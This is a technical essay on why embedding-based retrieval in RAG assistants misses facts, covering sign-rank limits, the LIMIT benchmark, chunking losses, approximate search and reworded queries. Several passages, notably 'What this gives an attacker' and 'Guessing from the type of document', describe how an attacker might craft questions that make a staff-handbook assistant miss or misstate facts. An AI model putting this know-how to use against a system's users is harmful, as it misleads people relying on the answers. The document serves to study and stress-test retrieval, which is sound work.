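The search succeeds on a row if every document marked 1 scores higher than every document marked 0. The scores form a matrix too. Each score is the dot product of two lists of $d$ numbers, so the score matrix has rank at most $d$. (The rank is the number of rows left after removing any that are combinations of the others.) The number of dimensions a task needs is therefore the lowest rank of any score matrix that succeeds on every row.

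Sign rank measures almost exactly this. Replace every 0 in $A$ with −1, then look for the matrix of lowest rank whose entries have the same signs. One candidate is

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&-2\\1&-2&1\\-2&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The signs match, and the rank is 2 because the third row is minus the sum of the other two. A rank of 1 is impossible, because all the rows would then be multiples of one row and their signs would be identical or exactly reversed. The sign rank of this task is therefore 2. Weller and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions needed, $d$, satisfies

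$$\text{sign rank}-1\;\le\; d\;\le\;\text{sign rank}$$

The gap of one exists because sign rank uses zero as the cutoff between relevant and irrelevant documents for every question, while a search only needs to put the documents in the right order within each question. Here $d$ must be 1 or 2, and it can't be 1 because three documents on a line always have a middle one, so $d$ is 2.

Matrices can have arbitrarily high sign rank, so for any fixed number of dimensions, there is a pattern of relevance that no embedding model can reproduce. The first version of the paper relied on this argument, but it is weak when each question has only a few relevant documents.

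### Five dimensions are enough on paper

If no question has more than $k$ relevant documents, the sign rank is at most $2k+1$, regardless of the size of the collection. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, point this out and give a short proof (S is the first author's full surname). Number the documents 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give document $j$ the vector $(1, j, j^2, j^3, j^4)$. To retrieve documents 3 and 7, take the polynomial

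$$p(x)=-(x-2.5)(x-3.5)(x-6.5)(x-7.5)$$

The polynomial $p$ equals about 3.9 at 3 and 7, and it is negative at every other whole number. Its five coefficients form the question's vector. The dot product of that vector with document $j$'s vector is $p(j)$. The same method works for any pair of documents, so five dimensions are enough to retrieve every pair from a collection of any size.

No real search could use these vectors, because rounding would erase the small differences the method relies on. Document 10 already scores −427, and in a collection of 50,000 documents the largest entries are about $6\times10^{18}$. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) analyse the margin, which is how far scores stay from the cutoff when all vectors have length 1. For pairs from a collection of 50,000 documents, their formula guarantees this construction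 a margin of only about $7\times10^{-21}$.

The version of Weller and colleagues' paper published at the ICLR conference in 2026 therefore requires a margin. Relevant documents must score at least $m$ and irrelevant ones at most $-m$. Take two questions with different relevant sets of the same size. Some document scores at least $m$ for one question and at most $-m$ for the other, which is possible only if the two question vectors are at least $2m$ apart. Balls of radius $m$ around the question vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius $1+m$. Volume in $d$ dimensions grows as the radius to the power $d$, so there is room for at most $(1+1/m)^d$ questions. If every set of $k$ documents out of $n$ needs its own question, then

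$$d\;\ge\;\frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/m)}$$

This proves that no query can retrieve some sets when $d$ is too small for the margin, but $d$ doesn't need to be large when $k$ is small. The handbook assistant's 2,000 chunks form about 265 trillion sets of five. With a margin of 0.1, the formula requires 14 dimensions, and even a small embedding model has 384.

The formula gives only a minimum, so the true requirement could be much higher. Bangachev and colleagues settle this by proving that the best possible margin for sets of $k$ is about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$, and that reaching it takes a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(n/k)$. Doubling the collection therefore adds only a few dimensions. Larger sets need many more, because the requirement grows almost in proportion to $k$.

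### Embeddings with no text behind them

Weller and colleagues also tested the limit by experiment. They used no text and let an optimiser adjust the question and document vectors freely to match the correct answers. A real embedding model has to derive its vectors from words, so the task should be harder for it. For each number of dimensions, they kept adding documents until the optimiser could no longer make every pair of documents the top two results for its question.

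| Dimensions | Documents at which it first failed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 36 |
| 20 | 120 |
| 30 | 261 |
| 45 | 626 |

A cubic curve fits these results closely. Extended to the sizes of real embeddings, it predicts that some pairs of documents become impossible to retrieve together at about 500,000 documents for 512 dimensions, 4 million for 1,024 and 250 million for 4,096. A large company could have 4 million chunks, and these figures don't cover sets of three or more documents.

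The extrapolation is doubtful, however, because the curve depends on the loss function, which measures the optimiser's errors. Weller and colleagues used InfoNCE, the usual choice for training text embeddings, which favours embeddings that score a question's relevant documents above the others. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sigmoid loss, which treats each pairing of a question and a document as a separate yes-or-no decision. With this loss, the optimiser needed close to five dimensions almost regardless of the number of documents. Weller and colleagues mention an earlier result of this kind in an appendix and suggest that InfoNCE needs more dimensions because it pushes towards the widest margin. That explanation looks weak, since the sigmoid loss also produced wider margins in the newer experiment. The cubic curve is better evidence about a training method than about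 geometry, though it could still matter because text embedding models are trained with InfoNCE and similar losses.

### LIMIT, a test of who likes what

To test how real models handle a task that needs many combinations of documents, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. Each document is a short profile of an invented person, such as "Ovid Rahm likes Quokkas and Rabbits", but with 48 likes instead of two. Each question takes the form "Who likes Quokkas?" and has exactly two correct profiles.

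The test is difficult because of how the answers overlap. A language model suggested things that people might like, and cleaning left a list of 1,850 items. Weller and colleagues chose 46 people, who form 1,035 possible pairs, and assigned a different pair to each of 1,000 questions. Each person is a correct answer to about 43 questions. Random likes fill the rest of their profiles. Another 49,954 profiles are never correct answers, and a small version of the test leaves them out.

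The table shows recall, the percentage of relevant documents that appear in the top k results. Finding one of the two correct profiles counts as 50%. The embedding models are at full size.

| Retriever | Numbers per embedding | Top 10 of 50,000 | Top 100 of 50,000 | Top 2 of 46 | Top 10 of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake Arctic L | 1,024 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 19.4 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3 Embed | 4,096 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 19.0 | 52.3 |
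| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 2.2 | 8.3 | 29.5 | 68.1 |
| Gemini Embed | 3,072 | 3.5 | 10.0 | 33.7 | 72.4 |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 4.1 | 12.9 | 38.4 | 75.4 |
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 6.8 | 18.9 | 54.3 | 90.0 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (multi-vector) | one vector per token | 34.6 | 54.8 | 83.5 | 97.6 |
| BM25 | none | 90.4 | 93.6 | 97.8 | 100.0 |

The best embedding model finds fewer than one in five of the correct profiles even when it returns 100 results. At most 13.6% of the questions can have had any correct profile in its top ten. Success on ordinary search tests doesn't predict these scores. Qwen3 Embed did best of the six models on BEIR, a standard collection of search tests, but second worst on the full version of LIMIT.

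A multi-vector model keeps a vector for every token instead of one for the whole text. It finds the best match in the document for each token of the question and adds up the scores, so "quokkas" in the question can match "Quokkas" in the profile directly. It does far better, but the ready-made model still misses nearly half of the correct profiles in the full version.

BM25 scores almost perfectly because the questions repeat the exact words of the profiles. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3 Embed's by 39%. BM25 then did worse than most of the embedding models.

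The task is also easy for a language model that can read the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro received all 46 profiles and all 1,000 questions in one prompt and answered every question correctly.

### Does dimension explain the failures?

Weller and colleagues partly attribute the low scores to the number of embedding dimensions, because scores drop when they shorten the embeddings. Promptriever's recall in the top 100 falls from 18.9% to 0.1% when they keep only 32 of its 4,096 dimensions. But shortening embeddings harms any model that wasn't trained for it, whatever the task. The comparison between models also doesn't fit the explanation well, since Qwen3 Embed has more dimensions than Gemini Embed but finds half as many profiles.

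The argument against the dimension explanation is stronger. As S and colleagues note, one dimension for each thing that people can like would be enough. A profile's vector would then have equal entries for its 48 likes and zeros elsewhere, and the vector for "Who likes Quokkas?" would point along the quokka dimension. The two right people would score $1/\sqrt{48}$, or about 0.14, and everyone else 0. This takes 1,850 dimensions, fewer than half of Qwen3 Embed's 4,096. The optimiser without text solved the small version with 12. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that real models fall far short of what their dimensions allow and that this suggests other weaknesses.

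S and colleagues looked for those weaknesses in a small single-vector Qwen3 model. One possible cause was the wording, since LIMIT has items that are easy to confuse, such as "iced tea" and "black tea". They built a version of LIMIT in which every item is a single token and the items have little in common. The Qwen3 model's recall in the top ten rose only from about 1% to 3%. The multi-vector model's recall in the top two rose from 27% to 97%, so confusable wording explains most of its errors but few of the Qwen3 model's.

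### What training fixes

Long lists of unrelated likes are rare in the text that embedding models learn from, so the models might only need training on such lists. Two studies that tested this seem to contradict each other. Weller and colleagues trained a model on similar questions about other items, and its recall in the top ten reached only 2.8%. They concluded that unfamiliar text wasn't the problem. S and colleagues trained a model on some of the LIMIT questions, tested it on the rest and got 40%. They concluded that unfamiliar text was a major cause of the failures.

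The second result is less impressive than it looks. The training and test questions share the same 46 correct profiles, and after training, recall in the top 50 was 100%, so the model had probably learned that only those 46 profiles are ever correct. Ranking those 46 profiles first in random order would give recall of 22% in the top ten and 4% in the top two, compared with the model's 40% and 12%. The model also scored zero on the version with single-token items, which suggests that it had learned little about matching a question to a list.

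Training on questions that name two items worked better. Recall on LIMIT reached 57% in the top ten and 28% in the top two, so training can teach some of the skill. But on MS MARCO, a large set of web search questions, the retrained model's recall in the top 100 fell from 63% to 23%, which an operator would be unlikely to accept. The multi-vector model learned LIMIT perfectly and lost only one point on MS MARCO.

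In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) examined the role of document vectors separately from that of question vectors. They kept the document vectors of two ordinary models fixed and, ignoring each question's wording, computed a vector for it that ranked the right documents as high as possible. These vectors gave a recall of at least 95% on nearly all of 20 datasets, including LIMIT. The vectors that the models produced for test questions rarely reached 50%, even after training. On LIMIT, a larger Qwen3 model learned its training questions perfectly but got 6.8% on new ones, barely above the 4% from ranking the 46 profiles at random.

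A question vector that would retrieve the right documents therefore usually exists, but the model fails to produce it from the question's words. The document vectors may still be part of the problem. With 2,560 numbers to adjust for a single question, it is fairly easy to find a vector that picks out two documents, but that vector may have no connection to the question that a model could learn. In Sciavolino and colleagues' birthplace experiments, retraining the passage encoder helped much more than retraining the question encoder, which fits this view. Wikum and colleagues also prove that, for one artificial task, a small network could compute the right vectors but a broad class of training methods would need exponentially many steps to learn them. They accept that real tasks may not resemble this one and that better training might close part of the gap.

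### Drowning in a large collection

On LIMIT, Promptriever's recall in the top ten is 90% with 46 profiles and 6.8% with 50,000. The two versions have the same questions, the same correct pairs and the same overlap between them, and differ only in the number of irrelevant profiles. This suggests that the drop in recall has little to do with combinations.

S and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model, since the scores of irrelevant documents roughly follow a bell curve. They define

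$$G=\frac{\mu_+-\mu_-}{\sigma_-}$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average scores of relevant and irrelevant documents, and $\sigma_-$ is the standard deviation of the irrelevant ones. Suppose a relevant profile scores at the average for relevant ones and $G$ is 3. About 0.135% of irrelevant profiles will then score higher by chance. In the small version, that is on average less than a tenth of a profile, so the relevant one nearly always beats them all. In the full version it is about 67 profiles, which pushes the right one far out of the top ten. The usual name for this effect is drowning.

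In this model, more dimensions reduce the noise. The chance that an irrelevant document outranks the relevant one shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions divided by the number of items per document. A document with many items therefore needs a much larger embedding than one with few items to be equally easy to find. For multi-vector models, the divisor is only the logarithm of the number of items, so adding items hurts retrieval much less.

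Adding documents to a collection can make relevant ones harder to retrieve in real text as well as in invented profiles. When S and colleagues mixed about a million MS MARCO passages into SciFact, a small collection of scientific abstracts, recall in the top ten fell by roughly 20% for single-vector embeddings.

### Bigger embeddings on ordinary questions

Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, trained models from two families at many embedding sizes, from 32 numbers up to 28,672. They didn't test LIMIT, so their results don't directly explain its scores, but they show how much dimension matters for more typical searches. The error measure was how badly a model separates a relevant passage from 256 random ones. It followed the curve

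$$L(D)=\frac{A}{D^{\alpha}}+\delta$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions and the other letters are constants fitted for each model. For one medium-sized model on MS MARCO, the fitted error falls from 0.148 at 32 dimensions to 0.027 at 256, but only to 0.024 at 1,024. More dimensions can't make up for a weak model either. A four-layer model with about 8,000 numbers per embedding still did worse than an eight-layer one with 256.

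These results suggest that current embeddings are already large enough for most web-style questions. The benefits of larger embeddings were less predictable on legal questions and searches for scientific papers, which differ from the training data, and some models got worse as their embeddings grew. Killingback and colleagues suspect that extra dimensions mainly help with rare features of texts, which hardly affect an average score. An attacker would look for those rare cases, so a flat average is only partly reassuring.

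Single vectors do have a true limit on some tasks. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) observes that earlier work, including Weller and colleagues' paper, left open whether one long vector could replace many short ones. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) answer this for ranking by constructing tasks where a single vector would have to be exponentially large, while a multi-vector model needs only a moderate size. On the paper's ANDOR benchmark, single-vector models did poorly and improved only marginally with training. LIMIT probably isn't a task of this kind, since 1,850 dimensions provably suffice for it.

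Together, the 2026 papers indicate that embedding dimension poorly explains the LIMIT scores. More likely, models never learned to encode long lists in a way that lets a query match individual items, and the right profiles then get lost among thousands of irrelevant ones.

### What this gives an attacker

The theorem is of little direct use to an attacker because it proves that unreachable sets exist under certain conditions but doesn't identify them. Weller and colleagues also say they cannot tell in advance which types of combination will fail. The probes described in the previous section at least point to particular names.

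Weller and colleagues' theorem also covers only searches that must return a complete set and nothing else. Systems usually fetch more chunks than a question needs, which makes it easier to get the whole set. In the example of four documents on a circle, two opposite documents can never be the top two, but both can be in the top three.

The geometric limit also doesn't explain why a search misses a single fact. With cosine similarity, every document can come first for some question vector, because a vector identical to the document's own scores 1, the maximum. Taghavi and colleagues describe their hard-to-retrieve entities as instances of the geometric limit, but they haven't shown that any of those entities is impossible to retrieve. It's more likely that the questions' vectors are closer to other documents' vectors than to those of the right documents.

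An attacker could still look for collections in which many different pairs of documents belong together. VentureBeat's *New DeepMind study reveals a hidden bottleneck in vector search that breaks* gives the example of a search over proposed code changes, where almost any two changes might both be relevant to some third one. Such collections seem unusual. When Weller and colleagues measured how much questions share their relevant documents, LIMIT scored 28.5 and four other test sets scored below 0.6. The VentureBeat article also quotes advice that a system has hit the geometric limit if it keeps returning only one of several needed documents. This symptom is not a reliable sign of the limit, because drowning also produces it.

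The design of LIMIT is more useful to an attacker than the theorem behind it. Its questions are short, ordinary and answerable from one line of text, yet most of them retrieve neither of the correct profiles. An attacker could look for documents that list dozens of unrelated things and ask about one item. If the staff handbook has a page of 48 shops that offer employee discounts, "Do we get a discount at the garden centre?" is a promising question, especially when the collection is large. Against a system that also uses BM25, the attacker would have to avoid the page's words too, perhaps by asking about "a place that sells plants".

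## Facts lost when documents are cut into chunks and indexed

A retrieval system can make a fact hard to find before anyone asks about it. The system extracts each document's text, cuts it into chunks, embeds them and builds an index. Any of these steps can hide a sentence that a person skimming the document would spot at once.

### A sentence cut in two

Suppose the handbook contains the sentence "Taxi fare claims lapse 45 days after the journey", and a chunk ends after "lapse". The deadline then falls in the next chunk, with nothing to show that it applies to taxi fares. Even if the search retrieves the chunk that mentions taxis, the language model can't find the deadline in it.

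Longer passages are more likely to be split. If the system cuts every $S$ words regardless of sentence boundaries, a passage of $L$ words has $L-1$ gaps where a cut could fall, so the chance of a split is about $(L-1)/S$. With hundred-word chunks, that is 8% for the nine-word taxi sentence and 59% for a 60-word rule with an exception at the end. The usual protection is to overlap neighbouring chunks. If they share at least $L-1$ words, one of them always contains the whole passage, so OpenAI's default overlap of 400 tokens keeps any passage of up to 401 tokens whole.

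Overlap has helped less in tests than this arithmetic suggests. *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Singh, 2026) used 800 questions about four Indian government rulebooks, including leave and conduct rules like those in a staff handbook. With 256-token chunks, an overlap of 32 tokens raised the share of evidence found in the top five results from about 0.87 to 0.90, but 64 tokens did worse than 32. *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (Bennani, 2026) found no measurable benefit on real Google queries, and *Chunk Twice, Embed Once* (2025) reports a neutral to negative effect on chemistry documents. One likely reason is that overlap fills the results with repeated text. When neighbouring chunks share half their text, five consecutive chunks contain only as much distinct text as three chunks without overlap.

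Splits probably do more damage when an answer spans several sentences. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QESChunker*, measured how often a search returns all the evidence for a question, and chose chunk boundaries to raise that rate. Their method uses practice questions with the necessary passages marked, and places boundaries so that those passages share a chunk with text the search is likely to find. It beat the existing methods in 19 of 20 comparisons. An operator who adopts it protects the facts that the practice questions cover, so an attacker might do better with an unexpected question about the same document.

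### A chunk that never names its subject

Good writers avoid repeating the subject of a passage, which makes its later chunks harder to find. Suppose a handbook has the heading "Taxi fares" and, two paragraphs later, the sentence "These claims lapse 45 days after the journey". If the heading ends up in the previous chunk, the chunk with the deadline may not contain the word "taxi". BM25 then can't match that rare word in a query, and the embedding reflects claims in general.

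Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* (2024) gives the example of a chunk from a company filing that reads, "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter." Anyone reading the whole filing knows which company and quarter this means, but the chunk includes neither.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed*, tested an extreme case in which a language model broke documents into single facts and each fact was indexed separately. Across six collections, these tiny chunks scored 18% to 22% lower than ordinary paragraphs, depending on the embedding model. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of surrounding context. A further test supports this explanation, as embedding the same chunks with their context raised scores by an average of 16% to 27%.

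A more direct remedy is to replace pronouns with the names they stand for. Jang, Hong and colleagues (2025) found in *From Ambiguity to Accuracy* that this improved both retrieval and answers. *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* (2026) proposes adding the subject to each sentence only after the search has fetched it. This helps the language model attach the fact to the right subject, but it can't recover a sentence that the search missed.

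### One fact on a page about something else

The taxi sentence shares its chunk with parking permits and bicycle storage, and a little arithmetic shows why this hurts. Many embedding models average the vectors of the words in a text. As a simplification, suppose the model averages one vector per sentence, and that taxi deadlines, parking and bicycles point in three directions at right angles. A chunk with one sentence on taxis, three on parking and three on bicycles then points along (1, 3, 3). A question aimed exactly at taxi deadlines has a cosine similarity with it of

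$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2+3^2+3^2}}\approx 0.23$$

Suppose another chunk is about hotel bills, and every sentence in it is only loosely relevant, with a similarity of 0.5. Its average vector has a similarity of at least 0.5, so it ranks well above the chunk with the answer. In real models, the words influence each other before averaging, so the numbers would differ. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026) describes the same effect in general terms, with the dominant themes of a long text diluting its details.

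In *PosIR* (2026), a retrieval test that records where in a document each answer lies, the widely used model gte-multilingual-base scored 61.3 out of 100 for documents in the 512-token group, 48.8 in the 1,024-token group and 32.0 in the 2,048-token group. The groups contain different documents and questions, so length may not explain the entire drop. Still, OpenAI's default chunk size of 800 tokens is within the range where scores fall.

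### Short, early and literal

Length is one of several features that change a chunk's score without changing whether it contains the answer. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) isolated each feature by comparing pairs of texts that differ only in that feature. They built the pairs from Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked the sentence that states each fact, and used 250 questions per test. Both texts in every row below contain the answer.

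| What differs | Text that scores higher | Text that scores lower |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The answer sentence alone | The same sentence followed by the rest of the article |
| Position | The answer sentence at the start | The same sentence at the end |
| Form of the name | "Seyhun", as in the question | "Houshang Seyhoun" |
| Repetition | The answer plus two sentences naming the subject | The answer plus two sentences that don't name it |

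Fayyaz and colleagues report t-statistics, which divide the average difference in score by its standard error. With 250 pairs, a value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. The values for the form of the name were 14.4 for a version of Contriever trained on web searches and 16.6 for Dragon+, another dense retriever. If the differences follow a bell curve, the exact name scored higher in roughly 82% of pairs with Contriever and 85% with Dragon+.

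They then combined the biases in a comparison of two texts. One repeated the subject's name twice and added a sentence that mentioned the subject but not the answer. The other contained the answer sentence with four unrelated sentences on either side. Eight retrievers selected the text with the answer in only 0.4% to 8.0% of cases. The text without the answer is artificial, although a contents page or a list of headings comes close to it. The text with the answer is more realistic and resembles the taxi sentence on the parking page.

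Length looks like the most promising of these biases for an attacker. Fayyaz and colleagues examined 60 actual retrieval failures and found a long document involved in 33, a mismatch in wording in 11 and an unfavourable position in two. A failure could have more than one cause. The sample is small, and most of the models date from 2023 or earlier.

Position bias may also be easier to fix. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) trained eight base models on questions whose answers all lay at the beginning, in the middle or at the end of a text. Each model favoured the position it had trained on. When ModernBERT-base trained only on answers near the beginning, its score for the worst position was 43% below its best. With balanced training, the gap was 9% and the average score was higher. Developers don't seem to train this way yet. *Attention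 Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval* (2026) reports that, in the PosIR tests, the bias was pervasive across ten leading embedding models and stronger in longer documents.

A sentence's position within its chunk is what matters here. A sentence on the handbook's last page, for example, could be the first in its chunk. An attacker can't work out that position without the text and the chunk size.

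### Copies that fill the results

Suppose the employer has eight offices, each with its own expenses page, and the pages are identical except for the office's name and the deadline. A question about the Cardiff office's deadline matches all eight almost equally well. The top five results may all come from other offices, in which case the assistant will probably give another office's deadline with no sign of uncertainty.

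*Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) identifies retrieval from the wrong document as a dominant failure in collections of similar legal documents, which share standard clauses. Adding a short summary of the document to the start of each chunk drastically reduced these errors. Anthropic also tried generic summaries but saw very limited gains. Its tests used program code, fiction and scientific papers, which are much less alike than contracts, so the summaries probably had fewer such errors to prevent.

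### Tables and scanned pages

A table's layout shows which label each number belongs to, and text extraction can lose that layout. A table of deadlines may come out as "Taxi Hotel Meals 45 30 30", and if a chunk ends between the words and the numbers, the next chunk starts with numbers that have no labels.

In Singh's tests, questions that required looking something up in a table were among the hardest for most search methods. BM25's top five results contained only 56% of the evidence for these questions. On a separate category of questions about the context of tables, the popular embedding model MPNet-base found 43%, while the other methods found 79% to 97%.

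Singh argues that retrieval failures come from ranking rather than document preparation, because over 98% of the evidence survived text extraction and chunking. This figure is probably too high, because the study discarded any question whose evidence didn't match the source text, so badly extracted passages may never have produced a question. The study also counted evidence as intact if a chunk contained 80% of its words in any order, so a scrambled table row could pass.

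A scanned page can be lost entirely because it is stored as a picture. If the system doesn't run text recognition on it, there is no text to embed and no question can retrieve it. If recognition garbles a name or a number, BM25 can't match it to the correct form in a query. Either way, the failure is easy to overlook because the document is in the collection and a human can read it.

### When the search skips the nearest chunk

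So far, the search has compared the question with every chunk. With 2,000 chunks and 384 numbers per embedding, this takes only 768,000 multiplications, but it becomes slow with many millions of chunks. As *RAG-Stack* (2026) explains, production systems therefore use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which skips most chunks and can miss the best one.

One common index design, IVF, sorts the vectors into clusters and searches only the few clusters nearest to the question. Suppose a page about parking contains a sentence about taxi expenses. If the page is in a cluster about buildings and the search covers only clusters about expenses, the taxi sentence never gets a score.

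HNSW links nearby vectors into a graph with several layers, with a few widely spaced vectors at the top and all of them at the bottom. As *SHINE* (2025) describes, the search starts at a fixed point in the top layer and keeps moving to the neighbour closest to the question until no neighbour is closer, then drops down a layer and repeats the process. In the bottom layer it collects the k nearest vectors it can find. The parking page's neighbours will mostly be other pages about parking, so a search that arrives among the expenses pages may stop without reaching it. Operators can make either method check more candidates, but this slows the search.

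In *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, Loh and Lee (2026) tuned three kinds of index to find, on average, 99% of the 100 vectors nearest to each query. Between 5% and 19% of ordinary queries still fell below 99%. When the queries differed in kind from the stored vectors, as real user questions do, and the operator had no past queries to tune with, the share was between 51% and 99.6%. Updates also increased the share. On one dataset, it rose from 13.5% to 22.3% for an IVF index after five rounds of replacing 10% of the vectors.

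These numbers sound worse than they are, because a query falls below 99% as soon as the index misses two of its 100 nearest vectors, and those two are often far down the list. More worryingly, Loh and Lee cite other work in which an index called DiskANN found 90% of the ten nearest vectors on average, but none of them for 4.8% of queries. Loh and Lee consider RAG fairly safe from such errors because one relevant passage can usually replace another. That is true of topics that many chunks cover, but not of the taxi deadline, which appears in only one chunk.

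An attacker who finds a question that causes one of these misses can normally reuse it until the index changes, because an HNSW search starts from a fixed point. Predicting which questions will fail is much harder. *On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space* (2024) presents an algorithm that does this for another kind of index, which groups similar vectors by hashing. Given a stored point that is far from the others, the algorithm constructs a query close to that point for which the index returns nothing. *Efficient Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026) points to the underlying weakness in the classical guarantees, which assume that queries are fixed in advance and not adapted to earlier answers.

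In both papers the attacker chooses the query's vector directly, whereas a user of a RAG assistant can only influence it through the words they type. *The Geometry of Hierarchical Navigation* (2026) cites experiments in which HNSW had to examine a constant fraction of all the points to be accurate, but on specially constructed data. An attacker who can only type queries might come across one for which the search misses the nearest points, and reuse it, but couldn't sensibly plan an attack around finding one.

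### Putting the context back

The best-known repair at this stage is Anthropic's contextual retrieval. Before indexing, a language model receives the whole document along with each chunk and writes 50 to 100 tokens that explain where the chunk belongs. For the revenue example, the addition names ACME Corp and the second quarter of 2023. The system puts this text in front of the chunk, then uses the result for both the embedding and BM25. Anthropic reported these averages in 2024:

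| Method | Relevant documents missing from the top 20 |
|---|---|
| Embeddings of ordinary chunks | 5.7% |
| Embeddings of chunks with context | 3.7% |
| The same, plus BM25 on chunks with context | 2.9% |
| The same, plus a reranker | 1.9% |

The fall from 5.7% to 3.7% is the clearest evidence that the added context helps, because the next step also introduces keyword search, which would probably have helped even without the context. Anthropic estimated that generating the context costs about a dollar per million tokens of documents.

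Late chunking achieves something similar without a language model. An embedding model that can take long texts first processes the whole document and gives every word a vector that reflects its surroundings. The system then cuts the document into chunks and averages the vectors within each one. In "These claims lapse 45 days after the journey", the vector for "claims" can reflect the heading about taxis.

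Zhou and colleagues confirmed that late chunking usually helps to find the right document in a collection, but it often made it harder to find a passage within one long book. Scores fell in 21 of 24 combinations of embedding model and cutting method, by an average of 4% for the least affected model and 53% for the most affected. They attribute this to chunks from the same document all absorbing its general themes and becoming harder to tell apart. A staff handbook is also one long document, so late chunking could make the taxi sentence harder to find.

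In *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?*, Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) compared eight chunking methods and found that those requiring more computation rarely beat simple cuts. The table shows the percentage of real Google queries for which the right document was among the top 100 results in a search of a million Wikipedia articles.

| Method | Gemma | Qwen | Snowflake |
|---|---|---|---|
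| Fixed-size chunks | 94.68 | 94.03 | 92.87 |
| Fixed-size chunks with the document's title | 94.95 | 94.28 | 93.13 |
| Contextual retrieval | 94.30 | 93.93 | 93.25 |
| Late chunking | 94.00 | 88.79 | 89.11 |

These results don't refute Anthropic's, because Caspari and colleagues count a search as successful if it returns any chunk of the right document. By that standard, a search for the taxi deadline succeeds if it returns the handbook's page on hotel bills. A method that helps find a particular sentence could therefore show no benefit. Zhou and colleagues' tests across collections have the same limitation. In a smaller test on medical documents, *Reconstructing Context* (2025) also found only a slight gain from generated context, from 0.303 to 0.312 on a ranking score that runs from 0 to 1.

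For most operators, adding the title or section heading to each chunk is a sensible start, since it takes almost no effort and often supplies the missing subject. It does little for a minor fact on a page with an unrelated title. Shah and colleagues warn that longer additions can dominate a chunk and make its embedding too similar to those of neighbouring chunks.

### Guessing from the type of document

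An outsider who knows only that the collection is a staff handbook can guess several of these losses. Handbooks put allowances and notice periods in tables, have versions of the same policy for different sites or grades of staff, and state rules under headings that the sentences below don't repeat. Promising targets would therefore be a single table cell, one site's version of a common rule, or a minor detail that has no page of its own. Company filings should be even easier to attack, since every firm calls itself "the company" and reuses much of its text each quarter. If a collection includes decades-old paper records, some of them are probably scans.

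Other losses are visible only to someone who has the documents. An employee with the handbook can see which sentences lack a subject, which pages have near-copies and which facts sit among unrelated material. To find sentences split between chunks, the employee also needs the chunk size and overlap, which determine where the cuts fall. The employee could then count through the text and mark each split sentence, although differences in how the system extracts the text would shift some of the cuts. This would not reveal the misses from approximate search, which depend on how the index groups or links its vectors.

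## Rewording, combining and negating questions

The misses described so far depend mostly on what the collection contains and how the system indexes it, but the form of the question can also make a system fail. An attacker can ask for the same fact with typing errors or unnecessary detail, or ask for something harder, such as two facts at once, a count or an exception. Some of these failures start in the search and others in the language model.

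### Typing errors and padding

Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, changed questions in five ways and measured how each change affected the search and the answers. GPT-4o wrote three versions: a more formal one, one padded with related but useless detail, and one that was deliberately ambiguous. A program made the other two by replacing letters with their neighbours on the keyboard in 10% or 25% of the words, leaving very common words alone, which produced questions such as "when does the cannes film festival takr place".

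The table shows the percentage of the relevant material that appeared in the top five results. BGE is a small dense retriever. The questions are real Google queries, HotpotQA questions (which need two Wikipedia passages) and biomedical questions.

| Questions and retriever | Original | Formal | Padded | Ambiguous | Typos, 10% | Typos, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google queries, BGE | 64.6 | 61.7 | 55.1 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 34.4 |
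| Google queries, BM25 | 35.9 | 32.8 | 23.6 | 23.6 | 25.9 | 17.1 |
| Two-passage, BGE | 71.8 | 69.3 | 66.9 | 64.5 | 62.9 | 47.8 |
| Two-passage, BM25 | 60.8 | 54.2 | 44.7 | 49.4 | 54.3 | 41.9 |
| Biomedical, BGE | 36.1 | 34.8 | 33.0 | 30.2 | 30.4 | 27.8 |
| Biomedical, BM25 | 45.2 | 37.9 | 25.0 | 33.4 | 35.9 | 29.9 |

The higher level of typing errors hurts retrieval most in every row except the last, where padding is worse. Padding hurts BM25 much more than BGE, presumably because each extra word can match irrelevant passages. A formal tone has the least effect. The drop for ambiguous questions is harder to interpret, because GPT-4o was instructed to make them unclear. Replacing "rapper" with "artist", for example, makes the question less specific, so the right passage may no longer be the best match.

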